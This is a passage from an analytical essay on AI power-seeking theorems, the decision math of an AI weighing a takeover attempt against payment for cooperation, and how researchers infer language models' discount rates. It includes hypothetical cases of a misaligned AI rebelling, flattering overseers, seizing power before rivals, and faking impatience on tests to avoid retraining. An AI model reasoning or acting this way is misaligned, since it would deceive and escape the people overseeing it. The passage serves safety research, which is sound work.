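Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that theorems of this kind do not support the fear of takeover. That fear depends on a claim Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which is that many intelligent agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money is useful for nearly everything people want, yet most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. A proof that agents prefer to keep running does not show how much they would sacrifice to do so. Power in Turner's sense is also just the ability to achieve goals, and an agent could use it to save whales.

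Thorstad also objects to the counting of states. Suppose developers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside, so entering serves at least as many goals as staying out. If agents would really enter, developers have an easy way to make them safe. But if a sophisticated agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour, and the argument about shutdown depends on that number.

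A defender could answer that only differences an agent cares about should count. The difference between paperclip factories and empty deserts matters for many goals, unlike the difference between the thousandth sheep and the thousand-and-first. This fix seems reasonable, but it requires some knowledge of what AIs will care about, and the theorems were supposed to work without that knowledge.

Thorstad also questions how much we can learn about real agents by rearranging their goals. A person might value helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would produce a robber, but that does not mean the person is honest by luck. Upbringing made the swapped values unlikely, and adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes would not make those values more likely. Training may make some goals much more probable than others in the same way.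 This casts doubt on the assumption that training produces goals at random from among those that fit, but it does not show that safe goals are more likely.

As evidence that AIs learn such values, Thorstad cites a conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. When asked whether it would give every human a tumour to cure cancer faster, the model refused for sensible moral reasons. Its answer is evidence that it understands morality, but only weak evidence of how it would act if it had much to gain. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, acknowledges that moral understanding and moral motivation are separate, and asks those who predict takeover to argue that AIs will lack the motivation.

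In 2019, Turner partly anticipated the complaint about random goals. Turner's worry was that so many goals lead to conflict that developers need a specific reason to trust the one they choose, not that they would choose goals at random. This makes the theorems an argument about the burden of proof, which gives developers grounds for caution but doesn't provide a probability of takeover.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) replies to the earlier of Thorstad's papers with a partial defence. Tarsney drops the discounted rewards and considers agents with arbitrary preferences over final outcomes. One position gives an agent more power than another if the agent can achieve every mix of outcome probabilities available from the other position, and can also shift each mix in any direction. Almost every agent would then prefer the more powerful position and accept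 some risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

How much risk an agent would accept depends on its goal. An agent that already has 90% of what it could hope for would risk at most a 10% chance of losing everything, so Tarsney's result does not show that agents would take gambles that usually fail. Tarsney also concedes that real choices usually open up some possibilities and close off others, so power alone cannot rank them. The theory predicts more when an agent has a good chance of nearly absolute power, because such power leaves few outcomes out of reach. It is therefore more informative about a strong AI close to takeover than about a weak one deciding whether to try early.

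Tarsney's agents have no discount rate, but the theory still makes an assumption about patience. It treats every outcome as equally likely to matter to an unknown agent, whether the outcomes differ tomorrow or only in the next century. If training tends to produce AIs that care mainly about finishing their current task, that assumption overstates their interest in distant power.

The dispute is largely about w and h. An AI that cares about people may value a world under its own control less than the present one, which would put w below c. It would also lose little if its developer replaced it with another AI that served people equally well, so its effective h would be close to zero. Patience would give such an AI no reason to gamble.

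### A parallel in the theory of war

Game theorists often expect a long future to encourage cooperation, because each side can punish the other later for cheating now. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, show that it can also encourage war, even when both sides are rational, know the facts, and would be better off with peace in the short run. If an advantage today leads to an advantage tomorrow, the rewards of winning accumulate, and a side that settles for a share of what is available now gives up the chance of a permanent lead. Skaperdas (2006) similarly contrasts war, which can benefit the winner far into the future, with "armed peace", which tends to preserve the status quo.

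Two rivals might together produce 100 a year and spend 20 of it on arms, leaving each with 40. A war would stop production for three years, after which the winner would receive all 100 a year and need no arms. Each side has an even chance of winning. This is the same gamble as before, with p = 0.5, w = 100, c = 40 and d = 3. War is worthwhile for a risk-neutral side if ρ is below about 7.4% a year. Both sides would therefore fight at ρ = 2% but prefer peace at ρ = 10%, because the discounted gains from a possible victory would no longer make up for the three lost years.

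The usual argument for cooperation relies on the threat of later punishment, but war can remove the opponent who would carry it out. An AI takeover would leave humans unable to punish the AI, while a small theft or an act of sabotage would leave them able to respond. A long future could therefore discourage a patient AI from minor offences and still make a takeover attempt attractive.

Humans would face a similar calculation. A government that cared about the next century and expected AIs to become stronger would have a reason to shut them down early, even if doing so required large sacrifices.

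## How risk aversion differs from patience, and what payment could change

A risk-neutral AI will stake everything on a tiny chance of success if the prize is large enough. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, gave a reason to expect more restraint from some AIs. Shulman argued that the "drives", computer scientist Steve Omohundro's version of instrumental convergence, are less threatening in an AI that might defeat humanity but cannot count on it. The worse the AI's odds, the more attractive cooperation becomes by comparison. Its choice depends on how good cooperation is for it compared with victory and defeat.

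Write C, S and F for the AI's utility from cooperation, success and failure. With a chance p of success, it attacks if p × S + (1 − p) × F is greater than C, which is the same as

p > (C − F)/(S − F)

If defeat is worth 0 and victory 1, an AI that gets 0.3 from cooperating attacks whenever its chance of winning is above 30%. Raising the value of cooperating to 0.9 raises that threshold to 90%. Shulman suggested that if developers cannot make AIs reliably safe, they might still build ones whose demand for resources is easy to satisfy, and make credible commitments that narrow the gap between the value of cooperating and the value of victory.

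Risk aversion is separate from discounting, so two AIs could agree that a salary is worth $500 today and that the universe is worth trillions of times more, yet make opposite choices about whether to gamble.

### A utility function with a ceiling

Forethought, which credits Shulman with exploring the idea in detail, wants developers to train AIs to be risk-averse about resources. Forethought's Elliott Thornley, who wrote *Risk-Averse AIs* with William MacAskill, recommends a particular form called constant absolute risk aversion. The running example is

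u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of the payments it expects. The first $100 adds 0.63 to the AI's utility and the second adds 0.23. Everything after the first $1,000 adds less than 0.0001 in total, because utility can never exceed 1. "Constant" means the AI treats a given bet the same way however rich it is, so past wages would not make it more willing to gamble.

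Suppose a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning unlimited resources and leaves the AI with nothing if it fails. Humans offer a payment x for cooperation, but the AI thinks there is only a 51% chance that they will pay. Winning has a utility of almost exactly 1, so the AI cooperates if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.50

Rearranging gives e^(−0.01x) < 0.01/0.51, or x > 100 × ln 51, which is about $393.18. Forethought rounds this up to $394.

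A risk-neutral AI with the same 50% chance would want more than half the universe even if it were sure of being paid. If it were only 51% sure, it would want 98%. The discount rate does not appear in either calculation, so these two AIs could be equally patient.

The $394 offer works because the AI's utility has a ceiling. Ordinary risk aversion would not be enough. An AI whose utility is the square root of its wealth would still demand a quarter of the universe if it trusted the offer completely, and 96% at 51% trust. Its utility keeps rising with wealth, so a big enough prize can always outweigh a modest payment.

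The ceiling also lowers the amount developers would have to pay an AI for specific tasks. Suppose they want a misaligned AI to do safety research that would cut its chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. If it could keep its fee after a failed rebellion, a risk-neutral AI would want almost 2% of the universe, whereas the AI in the example would want $1.99.

The exact degree of risk aversion matters less than one might expect. If the coefficient were 0.000001 instead of 0.01, the AI would be almost risk-neutral about everyday sums, valuing an even chance of $2,001 at about $1,000. Keeping it from rebelling would then take about $3.94 million, still a plausible price for the labour of a very capable system. But an AI that is too risk-averse may prefer a small theft it will almost certainly get away with to a larger, less certain payment. Given a 99% chance of getting away with stealing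 $10, the AI in the example would still prefer its 51% chance of $394, but one with a coefficient above about 0.07 would steal.

### What impatience does to the price

The $394 is a present value, so its cost to the developer depends on when the AI gets the money and how heavily it discounts the future. The table uses rates that compound once a year and assumes that wages continue indefinitely.

| Form of payment | Discount rate of 10% a year | Discount rate of 100% a year |
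|---|---|---|
| Daily wage, paid at the end of each year | 10.8¢ | $1.08 |
| Daily wage, paid every day | 10.3¢ | 75¢ |
| One payment after five years | $633 | $12,600 |
| One payment after ten years | $1,020 | $403,000 |

Even an impatient AI, with a discount rate of 100%, would work for about a dollar a day. For an AI that produces 100 tokens (fragments of text) a second, Forethought estimates that the wage at a 10% discount rate would be about 1.2¢ per million tokens, or 0.1% of what leading developers charge for their best models. At a 100% discount rate, the wage would be about 1% of that price. A developer might have to pay each running copy separately, since a copy may not care about money that goes to the others. Paying a million copies would cost around $100,000 a day at the lower rate and up to about $1.1 million at the higher one.

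Deferring payment is much more expensive when the AI is impatient. Raising the discount rate from 10% to 100% multiplies the wage by at most ten, but a payment deferred five years by about 20 and one deferred ten years by almost 400. For the less cautious AI, every figure in the table is 10,000 times larger. Deferring its payment five years would cost $6.3 million if it is patient and $126 million if it is impatient.

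Impatience has little effect on what this kind of AI would gain from a successful takeover, because billions of dollars bring it as much utility as trillions. At a discount rate of ρ = 1, a trillion dollars five years away is still worth billions today. By contrast, a risk-neutral AI that had to wait five years for its prize would not find a takeover attempt worthwhile if ρ were high enough.

Developers might want to defer payment because they cannot yet judge the work. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes raised this problem in a comment on Forethought's proposal. Suppose an AI is helping to make a much more powerful successor safe. It can rebel, give honest advice that humans may reject, or give flattering advice that humans will accept but won't work. If humans pay only for plans they accept, an AI that cares mostly about its next $500 has a reason to flatter them, even if disaster follows.

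Thornley's answer was to split the payment. The AI would get a wage whether or not humans accepted its plan, as long as it did what they asked and they didn't catch it doing anything suspicious. It would get a bonus later if humans survived and came to approve of the work. The AI would then have nothing to gain from flattery, but might earn the bonus by giving honest advice.

This gives the AI only a weak reason to be honest, because a wage worth $500 has already raised its utility to 0.993, close to the maximum. The certain prospect of another $500 in five years would add about 0.006 at a discount rate of 10%, and only 0.001 at 100%. That could be enough to make the AI give good advice if it were otherwise indifferent between good and bad advice, but it might not be if the AI disliked the work or had some other reason to want the plan to fail.

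### Replacement is not the same as impatience

For a risk-neutral agent, pure time preference and the loss hazard add up to a single discount rate, but this doesn't hold when utility has a ceiling. A developer can offset impatience by offering more money, but no sum can offset a high enough chance that the AI will be gone before it is paid.

An AI with no pure time preference and a loss hazard of 0.5 a year has about an 8% chance of lasting five years. If it must still be running to benefit from its money, a payment due in five years has an expected utility of at most 0.08, whatever its size, so the payment could never be worth as much to the AI as a 50% chance of takeover.

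A steady wage works much better. Suppose the AI fully trusts the developer to pay y dollars a year until it is replaced, and can spend the money as it arrives. If the time until replacement follows an exponential distribution with hazard h, the expected utility of its total earnings is

0.01y/(0.01y + h)

If h is 0.5, this exceeds one half when y is above $50 a year, or about 14¢ a day. Even an AI that expected to last ten weeks would cooperate for about $1.40 a day.

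Another commenter on Forethought's proposal objected that the developer itself constantly endangers the AI's wealth, through error, institutional decay or political change. An AI that escapes risks detection once, while one that stays risks losing its wealth every year, so a cautious AI might eventually prefer to escape. Thornley replied that the AI would behave almost as if it were short-sighted, because at any moment it wants roughly the next $400 and little more. At $10 a day, it would probably earn that sum before anything went wrong. With a hazard of 0.5, the formula gives this wage a utility of about 0.986, so the AI would rebel only if its chance of success were nearly 99%.

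An AI could also be paid after it has been replaced. Forethought suggests a charitable trust with a legal duty to fulfil reasonable requests from AIs. If an AI wanted paperclips and did not mind who made them, the trust could make them after the AI was gone. The hazard of replacement would then matter only if it also threatened the trust.

### Trust and the odds of victory

All these prices assume that the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid than to win a rebellion. If q is its probability of being paid and p its probability of winning, both by its own estimate, the required payment is 100 × ln(q/(q − p)) dollars. When p is 50%, an AI that is 99% sure of being paid would cooperate for about $70, and one that is 50.01% sure would cooperate for only $852. But if q falls to 50%, no payment is enough to make the AI prefer cooperation to a rebellion that could win it unlimited resources.

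An AI has several reasons to doubt a promise of payment. Its developer controls almost everything it sees, so evidence of past payments could be fake. Developers and users will probably make false offers to AIs, which would make real offers less credible. And an AI promised money in ten years may doubt that the promise will be kept if society changes radically. Forethought argues that developers should actually pay AIs, both during training and after release, and build up a long record that AIs can check against public documents. They could also reserve certain channels for honest offers. Small payments make this easier, since a promise of a few hundred dollars is cheap to keep.

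The same arithmetic applies to bribery. If an AI thinks there is a 51% chance that its developer will pay it $394, and at most a 50% chance that a stranger will pay it anything, it stays loyal however much the stranger offers. Threats are harder to dismiss. A cautious AI could be alarmed if a foreign power threatened to destroy its data centre unless it helped. Thornley expects AIs usually to resist, because developers can watch them more closely than outsiders can and could pay them to report threats. The AI also has to consider that the threat might be a test.

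An AI that becomes strong enough will eventually prefer its chances of winning a rebellion to any promised payment. Forethought concedes that paying AIs fails when they are nearly certain of victory. If the example AI fully trusted the promise of a salary with a present value of $800, it would not rebel until its odds of winning passed 99.97%, but at 90% trust it would rebel once its odds passed about 90%. Payment might therefore only delay the attempt, and a reader of Forethought's newsletter worried that it would also remove useful warning shots.

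Forethought hopes that weaker AIs would do enough useful work in the meantime. For a modest fee, they might reveal that they are misaligned, report security holes, or help make later systems safe. An AI in training has extra reasons to doubt its chances, because the training run may fail and an apparent opportunity to escape may be a trap. The argument is reasonable if AIs remain very useful but not yet confident of winning for long enough. If capabilities jump quickly, developers will have little time to make such deals.

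### Could an AI reason its way out?

Forethought considers it unwise by human standards to prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe, but sees nothing in this preference that would push even a sophisticated AI to change it. An agent with this utility function maximizes expected utility, so nobody can exploit it with a money pump, a series of trades that each look attractive but together leave it worse off.

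A common argument against risk aversion relies on repetition. Many people would refuse a 50-50 bet to win $200 or lose $100 but would accept a hundred such bets, since the chance of losing money overall is less than 1 in 2,000. An AI that expected to face many gambles, or knew that many copies of itself were facing them, might for the same reason behave as if it were risk-neutral.

Constant absolute risk aversion rules out this step. The AI accepts a bet only if the bet lowers the average value of e^(−0.01w), where w is its wealth. A single bet to win $200 or lose $100 multiplies that average by about 1.43, so the AI refuses it. A hundred independent bets multiply the average by 1.43 a hundred times, which makes the package far worse than a single bet, so the AI refuses that too.

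That answers the charge of inconsistency, but a real AI would only approximate this function, and Forethought accepts that the approximation could leave it open to money pumps. Forethought replies that any agent with limited computing power has this weakness, so giving the AI different preferences would not help. This is convincing only if training produces roughly the intended preference. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* investigates whether caution learned on small bets carries over to enormous ones.

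### When control looks like the safe option

A risk-averse AI could also want power because it dislikes uncertainty. If it spends its wages on paperclips, its actions will slightly change which people meet, which children are born and which companies those children found. Over centuries, this could greatly change how many paperclips the world makes. An AI that ruled the world would be less exposed to such accidents.

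Forethought calculates how much extra payment would offset this advantage. In its example, a successful takeover produces 1,000 paperclips free of background risk, while every other outcome is subject to an equal amount of random variation. Without the variation, the AI needs enough money for 392.95 paperclips to cooperate. However large the variation, it never needs more than 393.18. The difference is so small because a failed rebellion also leaves the AI exposed to the variation. If it rebels, it has a 50% chance of ending up with nothing and exposed to the variation, compared with 49% if it cooperates.

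However, this result assumes that background risk is just as bad after cooperation as after a failed rebellion. That might be false if, for example, a failed rebellion led governments to halt AI development, making the future more predictable. Let M be the average of e^(−0.01Y), where Y is the random change in the number of paperclips. When M is very large and the AI's trust in its developer is 51%, no payment is enough if M is more than about 2% higher after cooperation than after a failed rebellion. At 99% trust, M would have to be 50 times higher before no payment was enough. An AI that barely trusts its developer therefore has much less margin for error than the 0.23 extra paperclips suggest.

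Forethought gives a similar answer to the worry that an AI might seize power to prevent a catastrophe. An AI might want blue paperclips, hate red ones, and face a 20% chance that 2,000 red ones will appear. A successful takeover would prevent this, so a rebellion with even odds of success cuts the chance to 10%. Cooperating leaves it at 20%, but in about half of the cases where the red paperclips appear, the AI has been paid and can make 394 blue ones, which offsets 98% of the harm under its utility function. Cooperating therefore leaves a 9.8% chance of the full catastrophe and a 10.2% chance of one about a fiftieth as bad, which is very slightly better than a 10% chance of the full catastrophe.

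Both replies require that the AI can be paid and use the money before it is too late. One critic in the forum discussion of Forethought's proposal pointed out that an AI may know that rivals elsewhere will match its abilities within days. Doing nothing could then be the riskier choice, and a cautious AI might try to seize power before the others did. A developer could reduce this incentive by paying a lump sum that the AI could spend immediately, but this would help only if what the AI bought, such as a few hundred dollars' worth of paperclips, still mattered to it after a rival had taken over.

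## Inferring a discount rate from what an AI chooses

A developer that wants to defer an AI's payment needs to know the AI's discount rate. Researchers try to infer it from the AI's choices, using methods that psychologists and economists developed for people. The calculation is fairly simple, but several different motives can produce the same choices.

### From choices to a curve

Suppose a model can choose between $100 in 30 days and a smaller sum now. The researcher varies the smaller sum until the model switches. If it waits rather than take $71 but accepts $73, it is indifferent at about $72. Under hyperbolic discounting, 72 = 100/(1 + 30k), so the discount rate k is about 0.013 a day, close to the human figure that Rios-Sialer and colleagues use for comparison. An agent with a k of 0.005 would value the delayed $100 at about $87 now, so it would turn down an immediate $80 that the first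 model would take.

A single indifference point is not enough to determine the shape of the curve. Exponential discounting at 1.1% a day also makes $100 in 30 days worth $72. But at 180 days the hyperbola gives $30 and the exponential $14. Researchers therefore find indifference points at several delays and fit a curve to them.

In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) show a model a list of eight choices between small sums, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and ask for the number of the first question where it would choose the later payment. This saves queries but assumes the model has a single switching point. A model that would turn down $75 now but accept $70 now, given the same later payment, has no such point, and only separate questions would reveal that. *EconEvals* (2025) asks separate questions,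 with delays from one month to five years, and calculates an interest rate only for models whose answers are consistent enough.

Even a fairly consistent model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. The usual way to handle this is to assume that the chance of choosing the later payment rises smoothly with its advantage:

P(later) = 1/(1 + e^(−(L − S)/σ))

Here L is the present value of the later payment, S is the sooner payment, and σ measures how noisy the choices are. If σ is $5 and the choice is between $80 now and $100 in 30 days, an agent with k = 0.013 waits about 17% of the time and one with k = 0.005 waits about 80% of the time. The researcher chooses the k and σ that make the observed answers most probable. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that economists and machine learning researchers arrived at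 essentially the same formula from different starting points.

A model may also misunderstand the question. To check for this, *EconEvals* runs extra trials in which the prompt specifies an interest rate between 1% and 20%, and the model only has to apply it. Rios-Sialer and colleagues swap the order of the options and add deadlines that only one option can meet. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026), an experiment on a family of language models from Alibaba, multiplies both payments by the same factor. If a model prefers a later $2,000 to an earlier $1,000, but an earlier $10 to a later $20, its answers depend on more than the delay and the ratio of the payments.

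### Different reasons for the same choice

Suppose the fitted curve is exponential, with an effective discount rate r of 10% a year. This rate is the sum of pure time preference ρ and the loss hazard h, and the choices do not show how much each contributes. The table compares two AIs with the same r, assuming that each must still be running to benefit from a payment.

| | Insecure AI (ρ = 1%, h = 9%) | Impatient AI (ρ = 9%, h = 1%) |
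|---|---|---|
| Present value of $100 in ten years | $37 | $37 |
| Present value if nobody will replace the AI | $90 | $41 |
| Lowest odds at which it would gamble for security alone | 10% | 90% |

The two AIs would answer every question about money now or later the same way. The last row uses the earlier model of a risk-neutral AI whose only gain from control would be safety from replacement. Such an AI gambles if its chance of success exceeds ρ/(ρ + h). A developer who knew only that r was 10% could not tell an AI that would gamble on a 10% chance of success from one that would require a 90% chance.

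An AI that doubts it will be paid can also look impatient, unless its doubt is the same at every delay. An AI that does not discount at all, but thinks it has a 72% chance of being paid, values $100 at $72 whether the money is due in 30 days or 180. Because that value does not fall as the delay grows, a researcher can attribute the lower value to distrust rather than impatience.

A language model might also be repeating what people say. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found from models' written reasoning that recent models recognise well-known economic experiments and draw on the published results. They compare such a model to an economics student rather than a participant. *EconEvals* and the Qwen3 experiment instead ask the model for advice on what a user should choose. A model may recommend waiting because the delayed payment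 would earn more than a savings account, which is little evidence of how it would weigh its own future.

Attitudes to risk also make it harder to infer a discount rate from choices. Suppose an AI prefers an even chance of $100 today to a sure $60 in a year. It may be risk-neutral and impatient. At a continuously compounded discount rate of 25%, the $60 is worth only $47 today, less than the bet's average of $50. Or the AI may not discount the future at all, but enjoy risk. If its utility is the square of the amount, the bet has an expected utility of 5,000 and the sure $60 only 3,600.

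### What the theorems rule out

In these examples, the researcher chose the payments. Inferring a discount rate by watching an AI pursue its own goals is harder, because the researcher doesn't know how much the AI values each result. Economists face this problem when they use dynamic discrete choice models to study decisions such as when to retire or when to replace a bus engine. In each period of these models, an agent observes its situation, chooses an action, receives a payoff and moves to a new situation. The researcher sees the situations and actions but not the payoffs.

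Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, proved that one cannot infer the discount factor γ from such data without further assumptions. For any γ, any distribution of the random influences on choice, and any payoffs for one reference action, exactly one set of payoffs for the other actions reproduces the observed choices. This holds even when γ is zero, so a completely short-sighted agent could have made the same choices as a far-sighted one.

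For example, an AI might spend an evening backing up its files instead of doing a task worth 4 to it. Perhaps the backup is worth nothing now but 10 in the next period, and γ is 0.9. Backing up then has a value of 9, which is 5 more than the task. An AI with γ = 0 that gets an immediate 9 from backing up has the same advantage of 5, so it would make the same choice and deviate from it equally often. Watching more evenings of the same kind would not show which γ the AI has.

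Experiments with money avoid this result by fixing the payoffs in advance, but this works only if the AI values dollars as the researcher assumes. Otherwise, the researcher has to restrict the possible payoffs another way. Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018) showed that assuming a particular formula for payoffs can be enough. Abbring and Daljord (2020), in *Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models*, point out that this also depends on assumptions about the random influences. If those are left almost unrestricted, any discount factor could again fit.

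Another approach is to compare situations with the same immediate payoff but different futures. Abbring and Daljord give the example of an American drug insurance plan in which patients pay 25% of the cost of their drugs until the year's total reaches $2,510, and then the full cost up to $5,726. Short-sighted patients cut back only once the price rises, while patients who look ahead start cutting back before the threshold, when they still pay 25%. A researcher could give an AI agent a computing budget with a similar threshold.

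Even a comparison of this kind may leave more than one possible discount factor. In a numerical example by Abbring and Daljord, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 both fit the data exactly. An agent with γ = 0.34 gives a reward five steps away less than 0.5% of its full weight, while one with γ = 0.95 gives it 77%. Both values fit because an agent that cares little about the future but faces large differences in prospects can respond the same way as one that cares a lot but faces small differences. Apart from values very close to 1, the comparison does narrow the possibilities to a finite list, and in some problems to a single value. One such problem is deciding when to replace a worn-out engine, because replacement puts the agent in the same situation whatever came before.

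Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, faces the same difficulty when it infers an agent's reward from its behaviour, usually taking γ as known. Google has used it to learn drivers' route preferences from 110 million trips. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even with the correct γ, behaviour identifies the reward only up to adjustments that cancel out over time.

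Those adjustments cause errors when the assumed γ is wrong. Suppose a robot with γ = 0.99 is indifferent to passing through a certain room. An observer who assumes γ = 0.98 could explain this by a reward of 980 for entering and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving one step later, because 0.98 × 1,000 is 980. But with those values, a robot with γ = 0.99 would avoid the room, since the penalty would count for 990. Multiplying both numbers by a million would explain the indifference equally well and make the error a million times larger.

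*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves more generally that, however small the error in γ, the standard methods cannot guarantee that the inferred reward is closer to the truth than half the greatest possible distance. This is a worst-case result, and many small errors may do little harm. But it creates a circular problem for anyone studying an AI's motives, because they need the discount rate to infer the AI's goals and the goals to infer the discount rate.

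Hyperbolic discounting further complicates the inference because the agent's preferences change as time passes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, use the example of a gym. Joining has a reward of −1 now, exercising has a reward of −16 one step later, and the benefits of exercise have a reward of 30 a step after that. At k = 1 per step, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so joining looks worthwhile. Once the agent is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so it would rather go home. A naive agent joins and then doesn't exercise, a sophisticated one foresees this and never joins, and a resolute one joins and sticks to the plan. All three have the same reward and discount curve, so to infer either from behaviour, a researcher also needs to know how the agent handles its changing preferences.

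### Experiments that separate the causes

A researcher can separate ρ from h by changing how secure the AI is from replacement while keeping the sums and delays the same. In the table, a credible guarantee against replacement raises the insecure AI's valuation of the delayed $100 from $37 to $90, but the impatient AI's only from $37 to $41. If the AI cares about a result in the world, such as paperclips, the researcher could instead compare payments that require it to keep running with payments to a trust that would act on its behalf after it is replaced. The AI would discount the first kind of payment at ρ + h and the second at ρ, provided it trusts both arrangements equally.

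Mazyaki and colleagues come close to this design with a prompt about a national disaster, with scarce resources and an uncertain future. Two reasoning models then leaned towards sooner payments, though the delays were unchanged. But the researchers also told the models to imagine being human, and a disaster could affect a person's need for money and trust in promises as well as their expected survival. A cleaner prompt would change only when the developer plans to replace the model.

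Even that might suggest other things to the AI, such as that the developer is short of money and won't pay. Cook and colleagues describe a proposal by Gui and Toubia to reduce such confusion by telling the model what the experiment varies. In a replacement experiment, the experimenter would tell the AI that only the date differs and that payment is equally certain in every version. The drawback is that the AI then knows it is in an experiment.

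The easiest way to isolate distrust is to cut the delay to almost nothing, for example by offering $72 immediately or a promise of $100 in an hour. An AI that only discounts at 1.1% a day would accept the promise, but one that expects the developer to break 28% of its promises would still be indifferent. If an independent third party held the $100, the distrustful AI should then choose it. To test for imitation, the researcher can present the same trade-off in an unfamiliar form, such as computing time for a task, and check whether the model still gives the typical human answer.

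Removing the delay also separates impatience from a taste for risk. When the choice is between an even chance of $100 today and a sure $60 today, the impatient, risk-neutral AI from the earlier example now takes the $60, but the one that enjoys risk still prefers the bet.

Delay and risk are harder to separate when the AI makes a series of decisions. Cook and colleagues infer discount factors from a job-search task in which a model receives wage offers and must accept or reject each one. Suppose wages are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, the AI keeps any job it accepts forever, and it earns nothing while searching. A risk-neutral agent accepts offers above 27 if its discount factor γ is 0.5, above 63 if γ is 0.9, and above 87 if γ is 0.99. But rejecting an offer is a gamble on the next one, so the threshold also depends on the agent's attitude to risk. A risk-averse agent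 with γ = 0.9 and square-root utility accepts anything above about 50, and a researcher who assumed it was risk-neutral would estimate γ at 0.8. Testing the AI's attitude to risk separately, using choices without delay, would help correct the estimate.

All of these tests would be more informative if the choices had real consequences. A model that chooses between 19 and 20 cents in a questionnaire usually receives neither, so it loses nothing by giving whatever answer sounds sensible. Researchers could pay the AI, or offer something that matters within the task, such as a small score now or a larger one after twenty more steps. But no experiment can safely offer a real chance of taking over the world, so researchers will always have to extrapolate from much smaller stakes to draw conclusions about takeover.

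Researchers can also look inside the model. In activation patching, they run it on two prompts that differ in, say, the time horizon, copy the internal activity at one point from one run into the other, and check whether the choice changes. Rios-Sialer and colleagues used this and other methods to find the parts of a small Qwen3 model that affect its choices between short-term and long-term options. A simple classifier could read the preference best at layer 26, but adding a "long-term" signal worked best at layers 19 to 22. So finding a preference in a model's internal activity doesn't show that the same activity drives the choice. The Qwen3 steering experiment goes further and tests whether a signal derived from short-term and long-term text answers also shifts advice about money.

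The same approach might separate ρ from h. If suppressing a model's internal signal for "I will soon be replaced" made it more willing to wait, then expecting to be replaced would explain part of its impatience. This test would need a fairly specific signal, though. Rios-Sialer and colleagues could also read how reliable the model's reasoning was from many of the same layers, so those layers carry information about more than time.

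### When the AI recognises the test

An AI that knows developers are measuring its patience may choose its answers to influence the developers. Cook and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-4 describes itself as more extroverted and emotionally stable when it can tell that someone may be judging its answers. A misaligned AI would have a stronger motive to adjust its answers if it expected honest ones to lead to retraining.

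When the payments are real, an AI loses money by faking impatience, but the loss may be too small to deter it. Suppose a patient AI takes $20 now over $100 next week to seem harmlessly short-sighted, giving up about $80. If the deception raises its chance of a later prize worth $1 million to it by one in ten thousand, it gains $100 on average. An AI that cared only about this week would have no reason to build a reputation for later. Tests of patience are therefore least reliable for patient AIs, which may also have the most to gain from a takeover.

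Researchers could make tests harder to recognise, or compare the AI's answers with its internal activity, which may reflect a longer horizon than the answers do. To test this comparison, they could train models to have a known discount rate and hide it, then see whether colleagues who don't know the rate can work it out.

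## What tests of language models show about patience and risk

Researchers have run experiments of this kind on language models since 2023, mostly with hypothetical money. The first models they tested were much less patient than people. Some newer ones look far more patient, but the result depends heavily on how researchers ask the questions.

### Early models wanted the money now

Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's main models at the time. Each model played a survey participant and chose between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger number later. The second payment came one to 36 months after the first, at yearly interest rates from 5% to 200%, so the largest offer was 27,000 tokens. GPT-3.5's choices depended only on the length of the wait, not the size of the reward, so no discount rate can describe them. It did respond to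 the amounts when both payments came at the same time.

GPT-4 did respond to the interest rate, but it discounted much more steeply than people, whose rates in earlier studies were all below 100% a year. It became more patient when Goli and Singh had it explain its reasoning before choosing, but it was still less patient than people. Both models also chose to wait more often in languages such as German and Mandarin, which can refer to the future without a future tense. Earlier research found that speakers of these languages save more, so the models may have learned this pattern from their training text.

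In *LLM economicus?* (2024), Ross, Kim and Lo asked nine models to choose between a sum now and $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years. Three models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, passed a basic consistency test, and the researchers analysed only those. Across 217 versions of the question, with 100 answers to each, all three discounted more steeply than people.

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that hyperbolic discount curves fitted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. Larger models' preferences were also more coherent. In comparisons among 500 possible outcomes, the largest models preferred A to B, B to C and C to A less than 1% of the time.

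Larger models may therefore have something closer to a real discount curve, but they have probably also learned more of the research that describes people as hyperbolic discounters. When asked how it knew its answer, one model in the study by Mazyaki and colleagues replied that it had no preferences of its own and had estimated how impatient a typical person would be, citing work on hyperbolic discounting. Models do not always describe their own reasoning accurately, but this one had clearly learned what human participants tend to choose.

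### One model, two discount rates

In June 2026, Rios-Sialer and colleagues reported that language models were more patient than people on a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. Two small Qwen3 models, a Gemini model and a Claude model had discount rates (k) between an eighth and a third of the human figure of about 0.013 a day. The highest rate came from Qwen3-4B when it was playing a heroin patient. In its default role, its rate was about a fifth of the human figure.

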